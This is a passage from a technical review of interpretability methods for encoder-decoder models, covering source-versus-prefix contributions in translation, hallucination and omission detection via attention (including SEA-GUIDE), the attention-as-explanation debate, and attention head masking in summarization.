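Ferrando and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer German–English model and to M2M, which translates between any two of 100 languages. In the German–English model, the word at a given position supplied on average 41% of the influence on its final encoder vector. In M2M, which has twelve encoder layers, it supplied just over 47%. A cross-attention weight applies to one of these final vectors, and on average more than half of the influence on that vector comes from other words in the sentence.

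These percentages depend on the method. In an earlier study of an encoder-only model, Brunner and colleagues estimated that a word contributes only about 10% of its own final vector. They could still identify the word from that vector 93% of the time, so a small share doesn't mean the word can't be recovered.

The contributions in the fifth decoder layer had an alignment error rate of 38.8 against human word alignments, compared with 47.7 for raw attention weights and 38.5 after Ferrando and Costa-jussà's corrections. This comparison tests only the split within a single cross-attention layer. Human alignments can't be used to check the tracing through the encoder or the shares for the prefix.

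Earlier evidence that attention to the end token lets the decoder avoid taking in source information came from one sentence. Ferrando and colleagues tested this more widely by correlating the weight on the end token with the running vector's contribution in each layer. The correlation was high in almost every layer, especially the last ones. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, since weight on a token that adds almost nothing raises the running vector's share. In the later layers, the running vector also carries source information from the layers below (60% in the example above), so taking little from the source in one layer does not mean relying on the prefix overall.

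In M2M, the source share was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than for translation in the other direction or between English and French or Spanish. Zulu and Xhosa have fewer than a million sentence pairs of training data. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language the model handles poorly disrupts the model, but they say this needs more research. Another possibility is that the model splits Zulu and Xhosa words into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word tend to depend on the earlier ones. Comparing only the first piece of each word would help to separate the two explanations.

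### Working backward from the prediction

Voita, Sennrich and Titov had already measured source and prefix shares in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score of the most probable next token and works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much they raised its value. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and its inputs added 3, 1 and −2 to its value, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes to the encoder. No relevance is lost, so the amounts that reach the source and prefix words add up to the original score.

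Unlike ALTI+, relevance propagation explains the score of one particular token and includes the feed-forward networks. It also passes some relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, which ALTI+ treats as fixed. This might explain why the methods seem to disagree about the end token of the source. The end token influenced English–French translations more than any other input token according to relevance propagation, but contributed almost nothing to cross-attention according to ALTI+. A token with a near-zero value vector can still draw attention away from others, and it can affect other encoder vectors through self-attention. But the two studies used different languages, so settling the matter would require comparing the methods on the same model.

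In *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, a blog post about the study, Voita (2020) warns that relevance propagation can be inaccurate for individual predictions. The study therefore compares averages over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length and doesn't interpret the absolute size of the shares. ALTI+ also depends on how one chooses to measure contributions, so its maps of single sentences probably deserve similar caution.

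### Hallucinated translations

Translation models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the source. One hypothesis is that the model has stopped using the source and is just continuing its own prefix.

The first tests supported this. When Voita, Sennrich and Titov gave a model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as its prefix, the source share dropped at every later position, even if the false prefix was only one token long. Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and kept the cases where BLEU fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The model largely ignored the source in these cases too. But both groups caused the problem by disturbing the prefix, and errors that arise naturally may work differently.

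Training only on correct prefixes may make models rely too heavily on the prefix, even though they have to continue their own imperfect ones when translating. Voita, Sennrich and Titov compared an ordinary model with one that learned from whole translations it generated itself (minimum risk training). Given unrelated prefixes, the model with minimum risk training had a higher source share. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the share, while doing the same to the source words lowered it.

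Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, were the first to test the hypothesis on natural hallucinations. They used 3,415 German–English translations that other researchers had selected as suspicious and professionals had labeled, 323 of them as hallucinations. Dale and colleagues averaged the ALTI+ source share over the words of each translation and treated a low average as a warning sign. The table compares this method with the model's own log-probability for the translation and with LaBSE, a separate model that measures whether two sentences in different languages have similar meanings. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the method catches 90% of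 all hallucinations.

| Method | AUC, all | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

A low source share identifies translations that are entirely detached from the source well, but it is hardly better than log-probability at identifying hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues think this may be because a few unsupported words barely change an average over the whole translation. Its precision would also be lower in everyday use, where hallucinations are much rarer than in a set of suspicious translations.

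Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found evidence against the hypothesis. They altered the source instead of the prefix, by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a token, and collected about 2,200 cases in which an English–Chinese model then hallucinated. Using relevance propagation, they found the source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1. The end token's portion of the source contribution was similar in both, at 10.8% in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the originals.

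The hallucinations differed in how the model used the source. It relied on a few input words, mostly near the beginning, and kept relying on the same ones from step to step, whereas a normal translation moves through the sentence. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on natural hallucinations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.2 for German–English and 86.4 for English–Chinese. With attention weights as input instead, the same classifier scored 67.4 and 47.7. Without the measure of how little the pattern changes between steps, the original classifier's scores fell to 50.7 and 58.3.

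The two findings are compatible if hallucinations have more than one cause. A very low source share is strong evidence that a translation is detached from its source, but a model can also take in a lot from the source and still produce an unrelated translation, which the total share alone would miss.

Small additions are harder to catch. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe a large language model that translated "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch and added the name of North Korea, which the source sentence doesn't mention. They took inspiration from ALTI+ but had no attention weights when checking translations, so they ran a separate word aligner and looked for two or three neighboring output words with no counterpart in the source. This can suggest that the words lack support, but it doesn't show why the model added them.

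### The source share during training

The balance between source and prefix also changes during training. In a model that Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained on a million English–French sentence pairs, the source share first fell, then rose, and then changed slowly. After about 20,000 batches, the model relied on nearly the same tokens as it did at the end of training. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its words.

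Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*, used ALTI+ to track the source's share of influence during training in models that translate English speech into German text. Developers usually train the encoder on speech recognition first. A model with such an encoder used the source from the beginning, and the source's share stabilized at about 65% after roughly 6,000 updates. A model trained from scratch took about 30,000 updates to stabilize and never reached the same share. Alastruey and colleagues believe that the decoder ignores the encoder until the encoder's vectors become useful, and that by then the decoder has learned to rely on the prefix.

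To test this, they normalized the cross-attention output and the running vector in each decoder layer, then combined them with fixed weights of 0.65 and 0.35. With this change, the model trained from scratch improved from 20.4 to 22.2 BLEU, almost as high as the 22.4 of the model with a pretrained encoder. The results for Spanish and French were similar.

The experiment supports the idea that using the source too little hurt the model's performance, but it doesn't show that 65% is the right amount, since a version with equal weights already reached 21.6. A weight of 0.65 in every layer also doesn't amount to 65% overall, because the running vector carries source information too. If the shares followed the weights exactly, the prefix would keep only about 12% after two layers.

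### What the encoder's vectors contain

Attribution can show which tokens mattered but not what the model computed from them. In the toy example, "witch" has a share of 0.431 in the choice of "la". That share would be the same whether the reason was that the noun is feminine in Spanish, that it is singular, or something else. To learn what information the encoder extracted, researchers have to examine its vectors.

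The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to test whether the encoders of T5 and BART, another encoder-decoder, represent the state of a changing situation. Each text in one dataset lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The probe received only the encoder vectors for a beaker's opening description and had to predict the beaker's final contents.

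The probe on T5 was completely right about 75.5% of the beakers. Guessing that nothing had changed would be right for 62.7%, and the best probe on an untrained network reached 64.9%. The T5 probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts. The recovered information is incomplete, but it is a concrete example of context mixing. A cross-attention weight on the words "2 green" may fall on a vector that encodes that the beaker is now empty.

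Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, tested seven models for information about how sentences fit together, using seven tasks that included choosing a connecting word such as "although" and restoring the order of shuffled sentences. BART and the encoder-only RoBERTa did best overall, while T5 did poorly despite having the most training data. In BART, the information was easiest to read from the encoder layers, and Koto and colleagues suggest that the decoder specializes in generating text. Their experiments don't show whether the decoder uses the discourse information in the encoder.

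A successful probe shows that a fact can be read from the encoder's vectors, but the decoder may never use that fact. For example, a probe might find that "witch" usually refers to a woman even if the model were translating into Finnish, which has no grammatical gender. *On the Sub-Layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder* (2020) notes that earlier studies had found linguistic information in encoder vectors without establishing how much of it the decoder uses. Testing whether the decoder uses it requires changing the vectors and seeing whether the output changes.

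Li and colleagues used pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. One text ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the other with the second being emptied. They replaced the first text's encoder vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. The resulting vectors describe a situation found in neither text, in which both beakers are empty. T5's decoder then wrote an instruction that fit this situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original sets of vectors. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

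This is good evidence that the decoder uses information about the state of the beakers. But the swap replaced whole vectors, including any other information they contained, so it doesn't prove that the decoder relies on the feature the probe reads. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the model's wrong outputs come from errors in its representation of the situation.

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's decoder to interpret its encoder. The decoder receives the vectors from an earlier encoder layer instead of the last one and generates a full output, with no extra training. In one example, a version of Flan-T5 was asked for the capital of Colombia. Given the vectors from layer 8, the decoder repeated the question. It gave the correct answer, Bogotá, from layer 12, then Buenos Aires from layer 19, and Bogotá again from layer 24, the last layer. Across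 193 countries, some middle layers gave more correct answers than the last one, as long as the questions used normal capitalization.

In a small model that solves logic formulas, the middle layers gave partial solutions. For "either not d or not a, but not both", layer 3 led the decoder to make both variables false, which satisfies each half of the formula but violates the "not both" condition. Layer 4 gave a correct answer. A translation model showed a similar progression with an English sentence about Siminoff appearing on a shopping channel. The French output from layer 4 was about a television channel going up for sale, while the output from layer 5 had Siminoff appearing on the channel.

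Such outputs suggest which encoder layer computes something, but failures are hard to interpret. Whisper, a speech recognition model, produced no text from its first seven encoder layers. The information may not have been there yet, or the decoder may have been unable to read it. The decoder can also supply part of the output itself. In the logic model, it wrote variables and truth values in the correct order even when it received random noise. Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show which part of a layer solves a problem or how. And because the decoder never reads these middle layers in normal use, a correct answer from layer 12 shows that the information is readable there, but not that the final answer depends on it.

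## Generating text from data: using cross-attention to detect omissions

Omissions are easier to check in data-to-text generation, where the input is a list of facts, than in translation, where the source sentence comes with no such list. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (Juraska and Walker, 2021) uses data-to-text generation to test how much cross-attention reveals about omissions. Its method, SEA-GUIDE, reads the cross-attention weights of T5 and BART as they generate a sentence, infers which facts the sentence mentions, and uses the result to choose among candidate sentences.

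### A record and its sentence

*ViGGO* (2019) is a dataset of short records about video games, paired with sentences that crowdworkers wrote. Each fact in a record has a label, called a slot, and a value. One record tells the system to ask for an explanation and gives three facts. The model receives it as a line of text like this:

intent = request explanation | rating = excellent | genres = adventure, hack-and-slash, indie | player perspective = third person

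The model's output begins "What is it about indie hack-and-slash adventure games" and ends "that you find so amazing?" The question is fluent but omits the third-person perspective. It expresses the rating "excellent" as "amazing", so a simple search for the record's words would report two omissions instead of one.

Earlier systems often generated several sentences and chose among them with hand-written rules or a separately trained classifier. SEA-GUIDE also chooses among several sentences, but it needs no extra training because it uses the model's own cross-attention weights.

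### Three patterns in the weights

Juraska and Walker plotted the cross-attention weights of the smallest T5 and BART models for many records and found similar patterns in both. To detect these patterns automatically, they take the highest weight that any head in a layer gives to an input token. If a check uses several layers, they average these maximums. A token passes if the result is above a threshold. Different heads can favor different tokens, so the results don't sum to one, and several facts can pass at the same step.

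When the model copies a fact word for word, the first decoder layer puts its cross-attention weight on the word just written. The lower layers of translation models likewise align with the decoder's input word. In the running example, the weight on "indie" in the record should be high right after the model writes "indie". SEA-GUIDE considers only the token with the highest weight, applies a threshold of 0.9, and treats a mention found this way as certain.

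Paraphrases need a different check because the word the model has just written isn't in the record. In higher layers, the cross-attention weights shift toward facts that the model is about to mention. For a record with the rating "poor", the weight on "poor" first became high just before the model wrote the beginning of "distasteful". In the running example, a similar rise in the weight on "excellent" just before "amazing" would show that "amazing" paraphrases the rating.

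But the top layers often spread their weight over several facts that could come next. After "What is it about", the model could continue with either the genres or the perspective. SEA-GUIDE therefore averages only the lower half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.4 for T5-small and 0.3 for BART-base, which has more heads and spreads its weight more thinly. It treats the mentions it finds this way as provisional.

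The last check applies when the end-of-sentence token is the most probable next token. It averages the attention weights over all layers and uses a threshold of only 0.1. In one example, the record listed Xbox as a platform. The weight on "Xbox" was high at two steps where the model could have mentioned it but never did. At the end of the sentence, "Xbox" was the only fact with a high weight. SEA-GUIDE takes this as a sign of an omission and deletes any provisional mention of the fact.

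SEA-GUIDE then counts any fact without a recorded mention as missing. It correctly flagged the perspective in the running example, either because no check recorded a mention or because the paraphrase check recorded one by mistake and the end-of-sentence check deleted it. Juraska and Walker don't report which of these happened.

### Choosing among candidate sentences

SEA-GUIDE gets its candidates from beam search, usually keeping ten at a time. It picks the candidate with the fewest apparent errors and breaks ties by the model's length-adjusted log-probability. If another candidate for the running example had included "third person", SEA-GUIDE would have chosen it even if it was slightly less probable. Reranking couldn't have helped if all ten candidates had left out the perspective. Raising the number from five to ten reduced errors on ViGGO, but going to twenty brought little or no further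 benefit.

In one real case, the most probable sentence about the game *The Room* left out the genre "indie". SEA-GUIDE instead chose a candidate that included all the facts.

### Slot error rates

Juraska and Walker measured the results with slot error rate:

SER = (missed slots + incorrect slots + repeated slots) / all slots in the records

The running example misses one of three slots, so its rate is 33.3%. Other papers count different errors. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) counts missing and redundant slots, while *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) also counts information the model added. Juraska and Walker's version doesn't count invented facts, and SEA-GUIDE can't detect them.

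They counted errors with a rule-based program that took dozens of hours to write. It has lists of synonyms, such as "amazing" for "excellent", and checks for negations near words like "Linux". They also reranked candidates with this program to estimate the best result SEA-GUIDE could achieve. Besides ViGGO, they tested on E2E, a dataset about restaurants, and MultiWOZ, which covers several domains. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

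| Dataset and model | Greedy search | Beam search | SEA-GUIDE | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO, T5-small | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| ViGGO, BART-base | 2.70 | 2.02 | 1.07 | 0.39 |
| E2E, T5-small | 1.60 | 2.85 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| E2E, BART-base | 1.97 | 3.39 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MultiWOZ, T5-small | 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| MultiWOZ, BART-base | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

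The E2E result is the most convincing. According to *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019), the test set has 4,352 slots, so SEA-GUIDE reduced the errors of T5-small from about 124 with beam search to about 2. Juraska and Walker had also chosen the thresholds on ViGGO, so E2E was a new test for the method. Greedy search made about 70 errors, so some of the gain only makes up for a problem with beam search, which Juraska and Walker suspect is caused by errors in the E2E training data.

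The error counts on ViGGO are much smaller. The test set has roughly 1,370 slots, so the drop from 0.95% to 0.49% is from about 13 errors to 7. The sentences didn't get noticeably worse, with BLEU at 0.540 before and 0.541 after.

These figures depend on the error counter, so Juraska and Walker checked it against human judgment. For each dataset, one author and another expert reviewed every error that the counter had flagged in the output of one model with a relatively high error rate. They confirmed 37 of 38 errors on ViGGO, all 173 on E2E and about 167 of 176 on MultiWOZ. They also annotated samples of the generated sentences in full to find errors that the counter had missed.

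| Dataset | Program's error rate | Sentences annotated | Human error rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 2.77% | 72 | 2.19% ± 1.55 |
| E2E | 3.98% | 63 | 3.91% ± 1.73 |
| MultiWOZ | 1.19% | 290 | 1.35% ± 0.91 |

The program's flags are reliable, and its overall rates are consistent with the human ones. But the intervals are wide compared with the differences between methods on ViGGO, where a few counting mistakes could matter. In two of the five examples that Juraska and Walker print, the program wrongly reported an error and SEA-GUIDE didn't. One was the question "Are you generally not fond of Linux games?", where the "not" probably caused the false report.

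The comparison also favors the hand-written rules, because the same program chooses the sentences and grades them. It avoids sentences that it would mark as wrong, even if they are correct. This may explain part of the gap between 0.49% and 0.24%.

### Yes/no facts, repetition and invention

SEA-GUIDE most often fails on yes/no facts. In one record, *RollerCoaster Tycoon* is listed as available for Linux, but the model wrote that it isn't, and SEA-GUIDE reported no error. For such facts, the attention weight usually falls on the slot's name rather than on "yes" or "no", so the method can show that the sentence mentions Linux, but not whether the claim is correct.

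A possible reason is context mixing. The encoder may already have added the "yes" to the vectors for the slot's name, which would let the decoder get the value without putting much weight on "yes" itself. Nobody seems to have tested this. Matching words between the record and the sentence wouldn't solve the problem either, because sentences rarely contain the value. In an example from *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), the record contains "has_multiplayer = no" and the sentence calls the game "single-player only".

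Repeated facts are also hard to detect, because the decoder often puts weight on the same input tokens at several steps even when it mentions the fact only once. The method does not cover invented content. Juraska and Walker see no reason to expect a predictable cross-attention pattern when the model writes something unrelated to the input. In translation, a low total source contribution helps detect some hallucinations, but SEA-GUIDE tracks only individual facts.

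### Whether the model is "aware" of an omission

Juraska and Walker write that the weight on "Xbox" at the end of the sentence suggests the model "is aware that it omitted that slot". Juraska (2022) repeats the claim in *Diversifying Language Generated by Deep Learning Models in Dialogue Systems*. If "aware" means that the weights contain information about what the sentence has left out, SEA-GUIDE's results support the claim. But the claim is specifically about the last step, where the evidence is weaker.

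When Juraska and Walker added the checks one at a time for BART-base, the check that tracks copied words produced most of the improvement. Alone, it lowered the slot error rate from 2.04% to 0.91%, with a small loss in BLEU. Adding the paraphrase check restored BLEU but raised the error rate to 1.39%, and adding the end-of-sentence check lowered it to 1.09%. That last reduction would be about four errors on the ViGGO test set. For T5-small, the model in the Xbox example, the end-of-sentence check had a negligible effect.

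The threshold for this check is also easy to reach. T5-small has six decoder layers, so one head in one layer with a weight just above 0.6 can raise the average above 0.1. Juraska and Walker don't report how often facts that the sentence did mention also pass it. Many of these false alarms would have no effect in SEA-GUIDE, because the check can't delete a mention that the model copied word for word.

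In a stronger sense, "aware" would mean that the model registers the omission and takes it into account. Juraska and Walker suggest that after a question mark, the decoder gave a higher probability to ending the sentence than to adding the missing fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether changing the weight on "Xbox" would change the probability of ending the sentence. As with the end token in translation, the high weight may have contributed little to the output.

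*Beyond Facts* (2025) uses "aware" differently, for language models that give a wrong answer even after stating that they may not fully meet the request. T5's output here contains no such statement.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models perform poorly when asked what is missing from a text, and much better when placeholders mark the gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) attributes this to a gap having no keys for attention to match. SEA-GUIDE avoids the problem by starting from a list of facts that are all present in the input. SEA-GUIDE's own rules then compare that list with the finished sentence, so its success doesn't show that the model makes the same comparison.

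### What causes the omissions

Predicting an omission from attention weights doesn't show what caused it. By the last step of the running example, the model had already passed the natural places to mention the perspective. The weights at earlier steps could have influenced which words it generated, but they could also reflect an outcome that other parts of the model had already determined.

The cause may lie partly in the encoder. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, trained BART and T5 to describe sets of facts about people and places. They then trained a probe to predict from BART's encoder vectors whether the output would leave out a given name or value. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on omitted and mentioned items) was 77%, compared with 49% for a randomly initialized encoder, which is about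 the same as guessing.

Faille and colleagues also compared greedy search, beam search and two kinds of random sampling on 500 inputs. The sets of omitted items overlapped by 53% to 63% on average, which suggests the choice of procedure has a limited effect. They conclude that the encoder plays an important role, but caution that their probes show only correlations.

SEA-GUIDE's results suggest that the encoder usually doesn't lose the fact entirely. All ten candidates come from the same encoder vectors, and on E2E, choosing a different candidate removed nearly every error, so the decoder could mention most of the facts that its most probable sentence left out. The two findings are consistent if a weakly encoded fact can still appear in the output but is less likely to. They come from different datasets, though, and nobody seems to have applied both methods to the same omissions.

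In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) looked for omissions in summaries by changing a fact in the source and measuring how much the summary depended on it. They tested this with four language models on 80 matched pairs, with one summary covering a fact and the other omitting it. After they adjusted for the effect of rewording the fact, the method's AUC was only 0.591 to 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. Interventions on the input can also mislead, because a model may be sensitive to the wording of a fact as well as its meaning.

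## Summarization and translation: changing cross-attention to see what it does

SEA-GUIDE's results show that cross-attention weights can help predict omissions, but not that the weights affect the output. Researchers can test whether they do by changing only these weights and checking whether the output changes.

Changing cross-attention gives stronger evidence than observing it, but the results can still mislead. If the output stays the same, the information may have reached the decoder by another route. If the output changes, the model may no longer be working properly because such weights never occurred in training.

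### The dispute over attention as explanation

A well-known debate about such experiments began with models simpler than today's encoder-decoders. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. They tested models on text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their models used a recurrent encoder to read the text in both directions, combined the encoder's vectors with a single set of attention weights, and computed one answer from the result.

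Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with deletion. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.67. The recurrent encoder mixes context into each word's representation, which would produce this pattern.

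They also expected different weights to lead to different answers. To test this, they kept the encoder's vectors fixed and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model put a high weight on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Moving that weight to "was" left the output at 0.01, which means strongly negative. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

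One exception was a model that recognized diabetes from patients' hospital records. Shuffling its attention weights changed its output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words identify these patients, so the model has to attend to those words. *Is Attention Interpretable* (2019), a parallel study of text classifiers, reports that attention weights are only "noisy predictors" of importance, even for the inputs to the attention layer itself.

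Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the input, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them with numbers chosen separately for each text, which the model might never produce. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one.

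Their own experiments gave some support to each side. They first tested whether the models needed attention by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the news tasks from the rest of the study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

They then trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On IMDb, the second model's F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, where the maximum possible is about 0.69. So quite different attention could produce the same predictions, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

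The imitators' weights were also less useful to a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitator. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task.

This still leaves open whether the weights faithfully explain how the original model reached its answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their results should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide one true interpretation. But an imitator that attends elsewhere shows only that the task has more than one solution. The original model's weights may still have affected its answers.

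Researchers still cite both papers. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several changes to attention that the critique inspired, and mentions the question of why the faithfulness of attention matters when other importance measures already exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses attention over the sentences of a legal case, sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but it also reports a test in which the researchers removed the sentences with the highest weights and checked whether the predictions changed.

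### Changing attention in a translation model

Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter all left models that generate text to future work, and there are reasons to expect different results there. A decoder chooses among thousands of tokens at each step, so different weights are less likely to give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in question answering about news articles, the most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks, it was hard to change the meaning of the weights by random shuffling without also changing the answer. But a decoder can also use its target prefix, so it may need little from the input for some words, and changing one attention head in a Transformer leaves dozens of others unchanged.

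Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, ran the experiment on a recurrent German–English model with one set of attention weights per output word, so their results may not hold for Transformers either. They changed the weights for one output word at a time and kept the prefix fixed.

In one example, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar". Moradi and colleagues set the attention weight on "verfügbar" to zero and gave the highest weight to "alle" ("everyone"), but the model still produced "accessible". Context mixing may have contributed, since "alle" comes right before "verfügbar".

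They then counted how many words stayed the same across a test set of about 139,000 output tokens, separating content words from function words such as "the" and "is". They grouped the end-of-sentence token with the function words.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle at random | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest weight | 52% | 15% |
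| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the highest-weighted position | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest weight and spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions. They note that 68% and 21% are minimums, because a wider search might find suitable weights for more words. Their conclusion seems right for function words. The decoder needs some information from the German sentence, since almost none of its output stays the same without it, but the exact weights often don't matter.

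Attention does better as an explanation of content words. For 79% of them, all three changes altered the output, and 83% stayed the same when the model could use only the position with the highest weight. So in most cases, the weights pointed to a vector the model needed. Some of the content words that survived are easy to guess from the prefix. For example, "course" survived 87% of the time, probably because it often follows "of", and "states" survived 73%.

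The end-of-sentence token stayed the same 94% of the time. Moradi and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network track length, and they advise against using attention to explain why a translation stops too early. This is a reason to be careful with SEA-GUIDE's check at the last step, though the result may not carry over because SEA-GUIDE uses Transformers.

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar turned such changes into a measure of faithfulness in a follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). If the weights faithfully explain a prediction, disturbing the crucial ones should change the prediction. Training models to behave this way increased faithfulness by their measure without making the translations worse. So how well attention explains a translation depends partly on the model's training.

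### Masking attention heads in a summarization model

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, changed cross-attention in BART, a Transformer, to improve its summaries. Their method hides unimportant words of the article from chosen heads while the model generates a summary, without changing the model's parameters.

For one query q, the masked attention is

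softmax(qKᵀ/√d_k + m)V

where m has one number for each input token. The number is 0 if the head may use the token and minus infinity if it may not. Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, hiding the second token would change them to 0.88, 0 and 0.12. The two remaining tokens keep the same ratio to each other.

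Because of context mixing, the vectors that remain visible may still contain information from the hidden words. Heads without a mask can also attend to those words.

To measure how much each head could affect a summary's content, Cao and Wang first made masks using the human-written summaries. For each article, they repeatedly found the longest sequence of words that appears in both the article and its summary in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The mask left the matched words visible and hid the rest. They call this an oracle because a real system wouldn't have the human-written summary.

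They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words a generated summary shares with the human-written one. For comparison, they gave the same head equal weights over the whole article, an idea they took from Wiegreffe and Pinter. The effect of a head is the score with the oracle mask minus the score with equal weights.

On 1,000 articles from each of three news datasets, masking heads had the largest effect in the top decoder layer. For CNN/DailyMail, masking 15 of that layer's 16 heads gave the best result. The effect of masking all heads in a layer differed from the sum of the effects of masking each head separately, so the heads don't select content independently, which a heat map of a single head would not show.

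These numbers are limited evidence about how the model produces normal summaries. If a model scored 44 with its own attention, 45 with the oracle mask and 38 with equal weights, the effect would be 7 points, but the oracle mask would improve on the model's own attention by only 1 point. A large effect in the top layer could be partly because equal weights do the most damage there. The oracle mask also gives the model information about which of the article's words are in the human summary, and using those words raises its ROUGE score.

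For a practical system, Cao and Wang trained a separate model to predict which words are important and used its predictions as the mask. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN/DailyMail and from 53.00 to 53.52 on articles from the *New York Times*. The mask had almost no effect on XSum, where ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighboring words, went from 22.30 to 22.31. Cao and Wang think the method works best when summaries reuse a lot of the article's wording, as they do in CNN/DailyMail.

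The gains were larger when the summarizer worked with unfamiliar material. A BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 31.11 on *New York Times* articles without a mask and 34.98 with masks from a word selector trained on 10,000 *New York Times* examples. Much of this improvement must come from what the selector had learned about the newspaper's summaries, which was passed to BART through cross-attention.

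In their final system, Cao and Wang masked all heads in layer 1, the lowest, for CNN/DailyMail and 12 heads in layer 3 for the other two datasets, even though the oracle had the largest effect in the top layer. One possible reason is that the selector makes mistakes. If a mask in a low layer wrongly hides a word, the layers above can still attend to it, whereas a mistake in the top layer is harder to correct. The best place to intervene may therefore not be where the model normally selects its content.

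Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries. They preferred the masked version for informativeness in 36.0% of ratings and the normal version in 19.3%, with ties in the rest. They also judged faithfulness, which here means whether the summary is true to the article, not whether an explanation is true to the model. They preferred the masked version in 10.0% of these ratings and the normal version in 7.3%, or 15 ratings to 11, which is too small a difference to show an improvement. Agreement between the raters was also modest.

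The experiments are good evidence that cross-attention can steer what BART writes about. They don't show that the weights in a normal run, without a mask, explain the summary BART writes, because the mask comes from outside the model. To test that, researchers could hide the words that had the highest weights in the normal run and see whether their content disappears from the summary. They would also need to hide the same number of other words for comparison, since any mask might disrupt the model.

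### Giving attention maps to another translation model

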